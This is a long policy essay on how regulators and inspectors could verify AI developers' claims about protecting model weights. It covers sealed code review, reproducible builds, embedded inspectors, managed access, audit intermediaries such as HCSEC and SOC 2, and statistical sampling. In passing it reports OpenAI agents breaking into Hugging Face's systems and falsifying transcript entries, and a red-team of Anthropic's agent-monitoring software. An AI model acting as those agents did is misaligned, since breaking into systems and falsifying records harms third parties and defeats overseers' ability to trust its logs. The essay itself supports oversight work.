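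People who read sealed source code sometimes have to accept monitoring whose extent is secret. In a case about Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, the *Case Protective Order* (2011) from the US District Court for the Central District of California required everyone who read the source code to consent to monitoring. The published version blacks out most of the description of security in the room where they read it. The redactions may be a reasonable way to protect the room, but outsiders can't tell from the published version how closely Toyota could follow the readers' work.

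In a lawsuit, such monitoring mostly does tactical harm. TVIIM objected to McAfee's proposed log partly because McAfee could have used the record of printed pages to infer TVIIM's legal strategy. In a security review, the harm would be to the evidence. If an inspector searched on Monday for every exception to the two-approval rule, a developer that saw the search could write the missing reviews of those exceptions before the inspector asked for them on Wednesday. The developer might also repair a real weakness, which would improve security but make last year's controls look better than they were.

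The simplest way to keep a developer from seeing what an inspector searches for is to have an escrow agent hold the material, as long as the agent doesn't report the inspector's activity to the developer. If the material has to stay with the developer, the inspector can ask for a fixed copy of all the relevant records before the first search, so that later changes to the originals don't matter. The inspector can also run extra searches to hide the ones that are needed. The problem could easily arise in audits under the Illinois act, which may take place on the developer's premises.

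### Reading rooms for legislators

Legislatures have used reading rooms for confidential documents. During negotiations over the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the European Union and the United States never concluded, members of the European Parliament could consult restricted negotiating texts in a secure reading room. This arrangement suits a draft treaty because a careful reader can judge a clause by reading it.

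Source code is much less suited to this kind of reading room. A legislator alone with the printed code of an approval system would learn very little, because understanding it would require searching it, following references between files and perhaps building the program. A legislature that wanted to check a developer's claim should therefore adopt the courts' rules on experts and tools, as well as locking the room and collecting phones. It should also avoid using a room run by the body it is investigating, which could infer the members' suspicions from their searches.

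### Genuine code and a different program

A sealed review can reach the wrong conclusion even if the developer shows only genuine code. Suppose an inspector reads the source code of the system that approves requests to read the model weights. That code refuses every request with fewer than two approvals. But the servers run a slightly different version, in which an engineer can skip the second approval by choosing an "emergency" option.

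The checksums will all match, because the manifest lists the files in the room and those files haven't changed. The rebuild will also succeed, which shows that the files are enough to build a working approval system, but the inspector still won't know whether the servers run that system.

To find out, the inspector has to compare the program he built with the program on the servers. Comparing their hashes is easy in principle, but two builds of the same source code often have different hashes, for example because the build tools wrote the date into the program. The developer has to set up its tools so that the same source always produces exactly the same file, which is called a reproducible build. A match is then strong evidence that the running program corresponds to the code in the room. In the example, the hashes would differ, so the inspector would know something was wrong, but not that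 the difference was an emergency option.

The comparison is reliable only if the inspector's copy of the program matches the one running on the servers. If the developer supplies the copy, it could hand over one built from the code in the room instead, and the inspector couldn't check because the stand-alone computer has no connection to the servers. An inspector with longer access to live systems could take the hash himself. An attested build, in which hardware signs a record of the source code that went into a program, could also show that the running program was built from the code he inspected.

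Even a genuine match leaves two ways to cheat. Under the Delaware rule, the owner provides the build tools, and a doctored tool could add the emergency option to every approval system it builds. Both programs would then contain the option and their hashes would match, although the option appears nowhere in the source code. The inspector can guard against this by obtaining the same tools from an independent source. The other way is to change the settings. If the program reads the required number of approvals from a separate file, someone can change "2" to "1" without changing the program. The inspector therefore also needs the settings from the servers. Both results apply only to the servers he examined and only to the time when he examined them.

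### Support for parts A to E

Sealed reading helps most with part C of the claim about the weights, that each read needs two people's approval. An expert who can search the code can look for a way to bypass the second approval. If they find none, they have good evidence that reads made through the program need both approvals, provided the servers run that same program. The expert also has to ask whether an administrator could copy the files without going through the program.

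For part D, which concerns last year's exceptions, the inspector can confirm that somebody reviewed each recorded exception without taking the names of the staff and servers involved out of the room. But reading in a sealed room doesn't show whether the records are complete, so he may still miss unrecorded exceptions and, for part A, unlisted machines.

Sealed reading helps less with part B, the claim that the listed machines run the approved configuration. The inspector can learn what that configuration is and judge whether it is sensible, but to know that the machines use it, he has to examine them or trust someone who has. For part E, a skilled reader may find a route that a capable attacker could take. If he doesn't, he has still learned little about attacks that don't depend on the code, such as bribing two approvers.

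## Inspectors working inside the developer's premises

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded assessments, which would let outsiders observe live systems and question staff in the developer's offices. An inspector could take the hash of the approval program on a live server, follow a request to read the weights from the moment an engineer makes it, and ask the engineer what happens when the second approver is unavailable. A reader in a sealed room, by contrast, sees only fixed material that someone else has assembled.

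Staff often know things that nobody has written down, and Charnock and colleagues argue that an inspector on site is better placed to notice when documents don't match what people do. Their best evidence is a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, and described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours.

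### Terms of access

On 21 September 2026, Charnock and colleagues recommended that inspectors have the same access as employees who do comparable work, such as the developer's own risk assessors or the team that runs the system under review. They also recommended that the developer grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the inspector that reason.

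How much an inspector can see depends on which employees count as comparable. A risk assessor who studies how models behave may not be allowed to see how the company stores its weights. If the inspector had the same access as the risk assessor, the developer could withhold details of its storage controls without breaking the agreement. For a claim about protecting weights, the inspector's access should therefore match that of the engineers who guard them.

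In return for giving inspectors broad access, the developer could vet them, give them company laptops, supervise their work and log what they open. It could forbid them to take copies off site, and have a lawyer review their notes or an escrow agent hold them. It could also seat them away from unrelated work so that they overhear less. Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods, citing senior bank examiners in the United States, some of whom must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

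These controls can make on-site work safer than remote work, which often requires the developer to send login credentials over the internet. But an embedded inspector probably learns more than someone reading source code does, including things he was never meant to hear. The developer can also see from the logs what the inspector is looking for, as in a sealed room, and here no escrow agent can act as an intermediary.

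Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous because a developer's systems change quickly. Regulators in other industries already keep inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks and company laptops.

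The longer inspectors stay, the harder they may find it to criticise their hosts. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, has the same worry about inspectors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Rotating inspectors regularly would reduce the risk of capture, but each new inspector would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

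### The METR and Redwood review at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. According to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, rather than the two they had planned. OpenAI agreed to the further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of the report.

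The inspectors had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would together have had to read more than two entries a second to finish the message board alone. The inspectors gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and took about $400,000 in API credits to run.

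The inspectors had much less access than an employee would. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Greenblatt (2026), in a notice with the same title, mentions that OpenAI also defined which days were in scope. The inspectors therefore depended on datasets that OpenAI had compiled. Technical interruptions left about 10% of the agents' activity out of the transcripts, by one estimate, and about 7% of the transcripts were unreliable because the agents had falsified entries.

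Being on site helped with some of these problems. The inspectors asked OpenAI how it had built the datasets and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts, whereas the plaintiffs who inspected OpenAI's training data had to settle similar questions through lawyers and a judge. But OpenAI had agreed to this review after a public incident, when it had a strong interest in appearing open. A developer without a recent incident might be less patient with inspectors who ask to stay three times as long as planned.

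### An untried use

The pilot at Anthropic looked at monitoring, and the review at OpenAI looked at what agents had done, but neither examined how well the developer protects its weights. Charnock and colleagues also discuss on-site assessment of the security controls and permissions that restrict a developer's own agents. They write that such assessments "have not yet been trialed, to our knowledge", and that it is unclear how they would work in practice. They treat the protection of weights as a further application, which may need a separate pilot.

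The case for using embedded inspectors to check a claim like "no single employee can copy the weights" has a serious gap in its evidence, because it rests on two short assessments of other matters and on analogies with banks and nuclear plants. Security controls are also harder to open to inspection than monitoring records, because the inspector would see the layouts and settings that an attacker most wants, and might have to attack live defences to learn whether they work.

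There is little sign of change since September. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would announce details in the coming weeks. OpenAI did not say whether the assessors would examine security controls.

### Managed access

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention involve a similar conflict, because an inspector looking for a banned chemical may have to enter a factory or military base full of unrelated secrets. Under the treaty's rules for managed access, the host state may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers before the inspectors come in. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty. But if the host withholds full access to something, it must make every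 reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

Under managed access, the host has to try to fill any gap in the evidence that a refusal leaves. Charnock and colleagues recommend a weaker requirement, that the developer give a reason for each refusal. This tells the inspector why the gap exists but doesn't fill it.

Suppose an inspector visits a server hall to check part A, the claim that every copy of the weights sits on a listed machine. The list gives 400 machines for this hall. The developer has covered the labels and network diagrams, switched off the screens, and locked one cabinet that it says belongs to the billing system. The inspector counts 400 machines outside the cabinet. He still needs to know whether the cabinet holds a copy of the weights, but he doesn't need to read the billing data.

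The developer could show the inspector that the disks in the cabinet hold only 50 gigabytes, far too little for a terabyte of weights. The margin has to be wide because storing the weights at lower precision takes up less space. If the disks are larger, the two sides could agree on a program that searches them and displays only whether it found the weights. A simple search would miss an encrypted copy, so the inspector might insist that the developer also account for any data the program couldn't read. If the developer rejects every alternative, the inspector can report part A as unconfirmed for that cabinet without accusing anyone of hiding weights there.

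Managed access probably works less well for model weights than for chemicals. Chemical production needs bulky equipment and can leave traces, whereas an employee can send a file of weights to another building over the network or carry it out on a drive. An inspector who visits a server hall learns about that hall on that day, but still needs to find out whether there is another one.

### Staff who are afraid to speak

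Supporters of embedding could reply that somebody in the company knows about the other hall. A developer can prepare documents, but it can't easily control what hundreds of employees say to an inspector who eats lunch with them. This is a good argument if the employees are willing to talk. Suppose ten engineers know about a forgotten backup of the weights, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it. The inspector then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each engineer's chance of mentioning it to 3%, the inspector's chance drops to 26%.

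Charnock and colleagues accept that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that inspectors can't see. This worry soon became more concrete when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

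OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct but did not specify what information was involved, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including the three, for raising safety concerns, and repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors.

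The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told, verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they coordinated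 their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. It is unclear whether the METR review had anything to do with the decision. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not connect the two.

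The effect on an inspector may be much the same whichever account is true. An engineer at OpenAI now knows that the company dismissed METR's main contact, but not which conversation, if any, broke the company's rules, so his safest course is to say less. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the researchers are on one side of the dispute, and the colleagues themselves have mostly kept quiet. They might be afraid, but they might also agree with the company or be following legal advice.

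An agreement could reduce the problem by stating in writing what employees may discuss with inspectors. The legal protections that Charnock and colleagues propose are mainly for inspectors, who might otherwise be sued for testing systems or reporting what they find. The developer could similarly promise not to punish employees for answering an inspector's questions honestly, even if an answer includes a secret.

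Inspectors also have to protect their sources. If an engineer mentions a forgotten backup and the inspector goes straight to it the next day, the developer can easily work out who told him. The inspector would do better to interview everyone on the team privately, ask them all the same questions and inspect several other servers before the backup. This takes time, which is another reason to doubt that inspectors visiting for a few days can find out what a company would rather hide.

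### Presence and parts A to E

Embedded inspectors can probably help most with verifying part C, the claim that each read of the weights needs two people's approval. They can watch live requests, ask an employee to try a read with only one approval, and ask administrators whether they know of another way to reach the files.

For part D, on last year's exceptions, inspectors can ask staff about exceptions that nobody recorded. An engineer may remember a night when a colleague gave him sole access, for example. But the people who know about these exceptions are often the ones who broke the rules, so they have reason to keep quiet even in a company that never punishes candour.

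Having inspectors on site gives more limited support to A and B. Inspectors can walk through the halls, compare the machines with the list and read the configuration of any machine they choose. But they can't be in every building, and an administrator can change a machine's configuration after they have moved on.

To check part E, the claim that a capable attacker couldn't get round the other controls, an inspector may learn the most by asking the engineers how they would steal the weights. An engineer who has run the system for years is likely to know its weak points better than any visitor. But the answer is about as attack-relevant as a detail can be, and the inspector will still remember it after leaving the building.

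## Intermediaries who report only a conclusion

An intermediary is a third party that sees the details of a developer's security and passes on only its conclusion. An inspector might learn from an engineer how to steal the weights, but the regulator may not need to know the method. If the inspector describes it in his report, a thief can look for it in the regulator's files as well as in the developer's. Financial auditors have long worked as intermediaries. Shareholders don't see a company's invoices, but they can read the opinion of an accountant who has looked at some of them.

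An intermediary still learns the details, so a developer has the same reasons to vet the intermediary's staff and restrict their notes as it has with any other visitor. The relying party, however, sees only the conclusion. It has to trust that the intermediary was competent enough to find a fault and independent enough to report it, that it looked at the right systems, and that its wording fairly describes what it found.

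Suppose one developer in five has a serious fault in its approval system. If an intermediary finds such faults 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a developer that passes has about a 5% chance of having the fault. If the intermediary passes every developer, the chance is still 20%, but the regulator sees the same "pass".

### Three ways to report one finding

In an invented example, an intermediary checks part C, the claim that each read of the weights needs two people's approval. It examines last year's 12,000 recorded reads on the 400 listed machines and finds that a software update in March made one backup server accept a single approval for nine days. During that time, 41 reads had only one approval. The developer has since repaired the fault.

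| Form of report | What the regulator receives | What it still can't tell | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Two-person approval: fail" | Whether the fault affected 41 reads or all 12,000 | The control has failed at least once |
| Opinion with scope and exceptions | "Each recorded read on the 400 listed machines had two approvals, except 41 reads of backups over nine days in March. We did not look for other machines." | How the intermediary tested the records | Backups may be a weak point |
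| Redacted report | Thirty pages on methods and findings, with the server's name and the cause of the fault blacked out | Whether the hidden passages would change its mind | Much of the general layout, and anything the redactions fail to hide |

Reporting only a pass or fail discloses the least, but the result depends on a rule that the regulator may not know. The 41 reads that lacked two approvals are about 0.3% of the total. The developer fails if every read must have two approvals, but passes if the intermediary allows one exception in 200. A developer that can influence the rule can therefore influence the result without hiding anything from the intermediary.

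A redacted report lets outside experts criticise the intermediary's reasoning, but a long document is hard to redact well. If someone blacks out the server's name but leaves in the name of the team that runs it, an attacker may be able to work out which server it is. For most purposes the opinion with scope and exceptions seems the best of the three, because the regulator learns from two sentences how serious the fault was and that nobody has checked part A, the claim that every copy of the weights is on a listed machine.

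### The centre that examined Huawei's equipment

The British government relied for years on an intermediary to check equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. British phone and broadband operators used the equipment in their networks, and the government wanted to know whether this endangered national security. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government.

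Huawei owned HCSEC and agreed its budget each year. But HCSEC's staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ led the appointment of its senior managers. The staff read Huawei's source code in a building that both the government's security teams and Huawei's headquarters had approved for the purpose.

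From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre and advised the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. The terms of reference in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* required the Board to work by consensus, but gave GCHQ the final decision if members disagreed. They also required members to keep what they learned confidential unless the owner of the information agreed to release it.

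Each successive audience received fewer details. When HCSEC found a weakness, it told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes an exception for weaknesses of national significance, where Huawei might have to wait for the full details while the operators protected themselves, as happened in 2019. The public learned the number of weaknesses (several hundred in 2018) and their types, such as default passwords, but not their locations. The Board also disclosed that many products contained an outdated operating system, but described it only as well known and supplied by a third party.

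The Board decided each year from 2018 to 2021 it needed no confidential annex, so the public could read the same full analysis as the National Security Adviser. This is encouraging for AI regulators because it suggests an intermediary can explain an unfavourable conclusion at some length without publishing instructions for an attack.

### Why the Board could give only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the Board could give only "limited assurance", partly because HCSEC couldn't show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

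Part of the difficulty was that Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only a subset of the source code from its archives to send to Banbury. Huawei agreed to deliver everything again, and finished in 2017. HCSEC observed that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so its staff had evidently been working from incomplete material.

The other part was Huawei's process for turning source code into working programs. HCSEC wanted to build each product from the code it held and show that the result was equivalent to the program Huawei had shipped. This is a looser test than matching hashes, because it allows differences that someone can explain. Even so, by mid-2018 only one of four pilot products could be built repeatably. British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on versions of other software that they didn't have.

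The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives the causes. The machines on which Huawei built its software were cluttered with leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools produced different results from the same input, and HCSEC couldn't easily recreate many of the environments in which Huawei used them. Untidy engineering can make an honest developer's claims as impossible to verify as a dishonest developer's, so a regulator that wants to check an AI developer's approval system may first have to ask the developer to reorganise its build process.

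HCSEC had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC was glad to know that HCSEC had inspected those products, but it regarded the work as a special project that Huawei might not sustain. Each match also covered only one version. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and HCSEC had to analyse each one.

As the Board pointed out, a match does not show whether the code is any good. HCSEC kept finding serious weaknesses, and the NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would fix the underlying engineering problems. The NCSC was willing to offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects, which made the operators somewhat safer.

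### How far one could trust the centre

HCSEC reported hundreds of weaknesses in its owner's products, and its findings led the Board to lower its assurance. This is good evidence of HCSEC's independence. The Board also commissioned a yearly audit of that independence from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The government paid for the audit, but Huawei had a say in choosing the auditor because the chair and deputy chair both had to agree.

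The audit for 2020, summarised in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, is a real example of an opinion with exceptions. Ernst & Young concluded that the controls protecting HCSEC's independence had operated effectively throughout the year, but listed four deviations, including that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late and that the letter giving HCSEC's managing director authority over budgets and staff had lapsed on 20 December. The Board replied that the late deliveries hadn't affected HCSEC's work. Readers might still be concerned that Huawei delivered two-thirds of the hardware its examiners needed late, and they can consider this only because Ernst & Young reported the numbers.

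But the audit did not cover the quality of HCSEC's technical work or whether the arrangement was appropriate. The NCSC, whose head chaired the Board, reviewed the technical work. Someone who trusted the British government had good grounds to rely on the result. The arrangement offered less to anyone who suspected the government of wanting to exclude a Chinese competitor, although Huawei's own representatives had agreed to the reports.

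Because Huawei owned HCSEC, the trade restrictions that the United States imposed on Huawei's British subsidiary in 2019 also applied to HCSEC and delayed some of its testing tools. HCSEC moved to a separate company in November 2020. That year a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. If someone else chooses what an intermediary examines, its reports can mislead people even when it is free to report whatever it finds. The Board insisted that the NCSC alone must choose the products.

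A company can overstate an intermediary's conclusion. Huawei (2019), for example, announced that the Board's latest report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors" (hidden ways in). The Board had made the narrower statement that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had identified resulted from interference by the Chinese state. HCSEC could hardly have ruled out a backdoor in the running software, because it couldn't confirm that the software matched the code it had read. A regulator should therefore insist on receiving the conclusion directly from the intermediary, in its own words.

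HCSEC also had an advantage that an AI regulator would lack. The operators had Huawei's finished software in their own networks, so there was a copy outside Huawei's control to compare with the source code. A frontier developer's approval system runs only on the developer's servers.

### SOC 2 reports

Few companies have 38 cleared specialists examining them full time. A business that buys online services is more likely to ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. The firm follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can also choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

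In a type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date, which supports a claim that they existed. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests and any deviations, so it supports a claim that they worked. A type 1 report would give almost no support for part D, the claim that every exception last year was recorded and reviewed.

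Suppliers normally give the report only to customers and prospective customers who promise to keep it confidential. They can also publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, which omits the detailed tests and results. Having two versions is a reasonable way to let an insurer read about a deviation without making it public.

The main weakness is that management decides what the report covers. Management writes a description of the system, and the auditor gives an opinion only on what that description covers. An AI developer could get a clean report on the website where customers use its models, while the description leaves out the machines that train the models and store the weights. The report might be accurate, but a customer who asked only whether the developer "has SOC 2" would probably assume that it covered the weights.

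Management also chooses which controls to use to meet the general criteria, so two developers with clean reports may protect their weights very differently. One might require two approvals each time someone reads the weights, while the other might only have a manager review who has access once a year. Before relying on a report, a regulator should at least check that the description covers the systems that hold the weights and that the list of tests includes the controls it cares about.

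### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps other companies prepare for SOC 2 audits. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous account called Deepdelver published a long article on 18 March 2026 accusing Delve of generating fraudulent audit reports, and that technology firms were distancing themselves from the company. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accuser also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

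The most specific allegation, as relayed by Development Corporate, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports (99.8%) contained the same standard text. The text included grammatical errors and sentences that made no sense.

Delve denies the accusations. In a reply quoted by AIChief, it said that it gives customers templates for documenting their own processes, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". It also said that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms.

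These accounts don't settle who is right. Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors use standard phrases and small software companies often have similar controls. Shared mistakes are more worrying because they suggest that nobody read the text carefully. Even so, a careless writer may still have done the tests.

Even if every allegation is true, a customer with a single report would have had little chance of noticing the repetition. It is obvious only to someone who can compare many reports, and hardly anyone can because the reports are confidential. A regulator could compare them if every intermediary in the industry had to send it a copy of each report. IANS warns that companies that relied on certifications may be liable if those certifications turn out to be flawed, so these companies have good reason to want such comparisons.

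### Who picks and pays the intermediary

In an ordinary SOC 2 audit, the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor. Even an honest auditor knows that he may lose the client if he writes a harsh report. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $500,000 a year and the firm hopes to keep the work for ten years. Then $5 million in fees depends on the developer's goodwill. The Illinois act forbids a fee that depends on the result of the audit, but the firm still has an incentive to go easy on the developer, because a fixed fee also ends when the developer hires someone else.

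Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

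One such way would be for the regulator to assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from a fund to which all developers contribute. A second firm could then repeat some of the work. The auditor would have little reason to be lenient, because the developer couldn't reward it and the second firm might expose what it had missed.

Each change of auditor brings in another group of people who learn where the weights are and how the alarms work, which matters more for security than for ordinary accounts. If a developer changes auditor every two years and each team has five people, 25 outsiders will know these details after a decade, compared with perhaps ten if one firm keeps the job with normal staff turnover. The regulator might reasonably accept a longer term, say five years, as long as the developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

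Huawei funded HCSEC, but the government paid the firm that checked the centre's independence, and GCHQ controlled who ran the centre. This suggests that who funds an examiner may matter less than who can dismiss them, though it is only one case, and the examiners were backed by an intelligence agency.

### Checking what a developer has blacked out

An intermediary can also read the full version of a document that the developer has published with redactions, and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The same procedure could work for a report on security, such as the protection of model weights.

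In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the general nature and scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, and whether they reasonably balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. It also checked whether any redacted passage was material to its substantive disagreements with the report.

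Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found those labels appropriate, although one of the passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", which METR would have changed to "public safety and operational security reasons". METR judged that disclosing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could reveal part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

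This is more useful than Anthropic's labels alone, because readers also have an outsider's word that the redactions don't hide the main problem. However, METR checked only what Anthropic had written in the report and then redacted. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not review whether each piece of that information belonged in the report. A developer could hide an embarrassing fact by leaving it out of the report, and there would be no redaction to review.

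Anthropic also had some power over the reviewer, METR. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model had been trained, and disclosed the change. Anthropic could also have vetoed the entire review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. A reviewer who knows about a veto might still soften their criticism in advance. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

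### Judging a conclusion without its basis

Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell a sound conclusion from a lucky or dishonest one. Having another organisation vouch for the intermediary only moves the problem, because the basis for that assurance is hidden too. No form of reporting lets outsiders repeat the intermediary's work without the details, but they can still learn enough to decide how much weight to give the conclusion.

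The easiest way for an intermediary to help is to state clearly what it did and did not examine. A regulator that reads "We did not look for other machines" knows that someone still has to check part A, however good the examination was. The statement reveals almost nothing the developer needs to keep secret.

A second reviewer can catch mistakes in the examination itself. If two reviewers work independently and each misses a given fault 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But reviewers are seldom fully independent. Ten reviewers reading the incomplete code that Huawei first sent to Banbury would all have missed whatever was in the absent files. The second reviewer should therefore gather some of its own evidence rather than reread the first reviewer's file. Because it will also learn many of the same secrets, the regulator might reserve a second review for the most important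 claims.

The regulator can also require the intermediary to declare whether a redaction is material, meaning that a reader who saw the hidden passage might reach a different conclusion. METR addressed this voluntarily. The Illinois act requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, but an auditor who has read the full text would be a more reliable source, because the developer has a motive to conceal problems. The declaration can give away some information, since an attacker who reads that "redaction 14 is material" learns which passage is worth stealing. The auditor could avoid this by publishing a single statement for the whole document and telling the regulator privately which passage it meant.

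## Sampling evidence when the developer can prepare

The intermediary in the invented example examined all 12,000 recorded reads of the weights, but few checkers would have the time. At ten minutes a read, that takes 2,000 hours, about a year for one person. Checkers therefore usually examine some of the records and draw a conclusion about the rest. Sampling also protects the developer's secrets, because a checker who examines 59 reads learns the servers and approvers for only those 59.

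The population is everything a claim covers, and each thing in it is an item. The sample is the set of items the checker examines. If the claim is that every read last year had two approvals, the population is all of last year's reads, an item is one read, and a deviation is a read with fewer than two approvals.

### What a clean sample supports

Suppose that a share *p* of the items are deviations and the checker draws *n* items at random. The chance that any one item is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one deviation is therefore

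1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the reads lack an approval, a sample of 59 includes at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or roughly 0.048. At any higher rate, a clean sample is even less likely. A checker who finds no unapproved reads among the 59 can therefore say that the sample supports "under 5% lack an approval" at 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is under 5% also depends on how likely a high rate seemed beforehand, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance.

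| Items examined, all sound | What the sample supports at 95% confidence | Chance that it includes the only unprotected server among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Under about 11% deviate | 0.25% |
| 59 | Under 5% deviate | 0.59% |
| 299 | Under 1% deviate | 2.99% |

As a rule of thumb, the rate in the middle column is 3 divided by the number of items. If a SOC 2 report lists 25 clean tests of a control, the control may still have failed one time in ten. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 clean items support the same conclusion whether the population is 12,000 reads or 12 million.

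The formula assumes that the checker recognises every deviation he sees. If he notices only 80% of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and his chance of finding a deviation among 59 items falls from 95% to 91%. Choosing the items at random matters much more than noticing every deviation. If the developer chooses them, a clean sample shows only that the developer has 59 items without deviations.

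Deviations also tend to cluster. In the invented example, the 41 reads with a single approval all came from one backup server over nine days. A random sample of 59 reads from the whole year would include any of them only about 18% of the time. A checker who knows that software updates often break controls could improve his chances by drawing extra reads from the days after each update.

### When one failure is enough

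A deviation rate is a sensible measure when each deviation does only a little harm. If 1% of a company's invoices contain small errors, its accounts are still roughly right. But if 1% of 10,000 servers lack a control, an attacker needs to find only one of those 100. The attacker will also search for them deliberately, whereas the checker samples at random.

If only one of the 10,000 servers lacks the control, a sample of 59 has a 0.59% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the checker would have to examine 9,500 servers, so he might as well examine them all. This is practical for settings that a computer can read. A program could collect the configuration of every listed server overnight, and the checker could test the program by comparing its output for a sample of 59 servers with what he finds on them himself.

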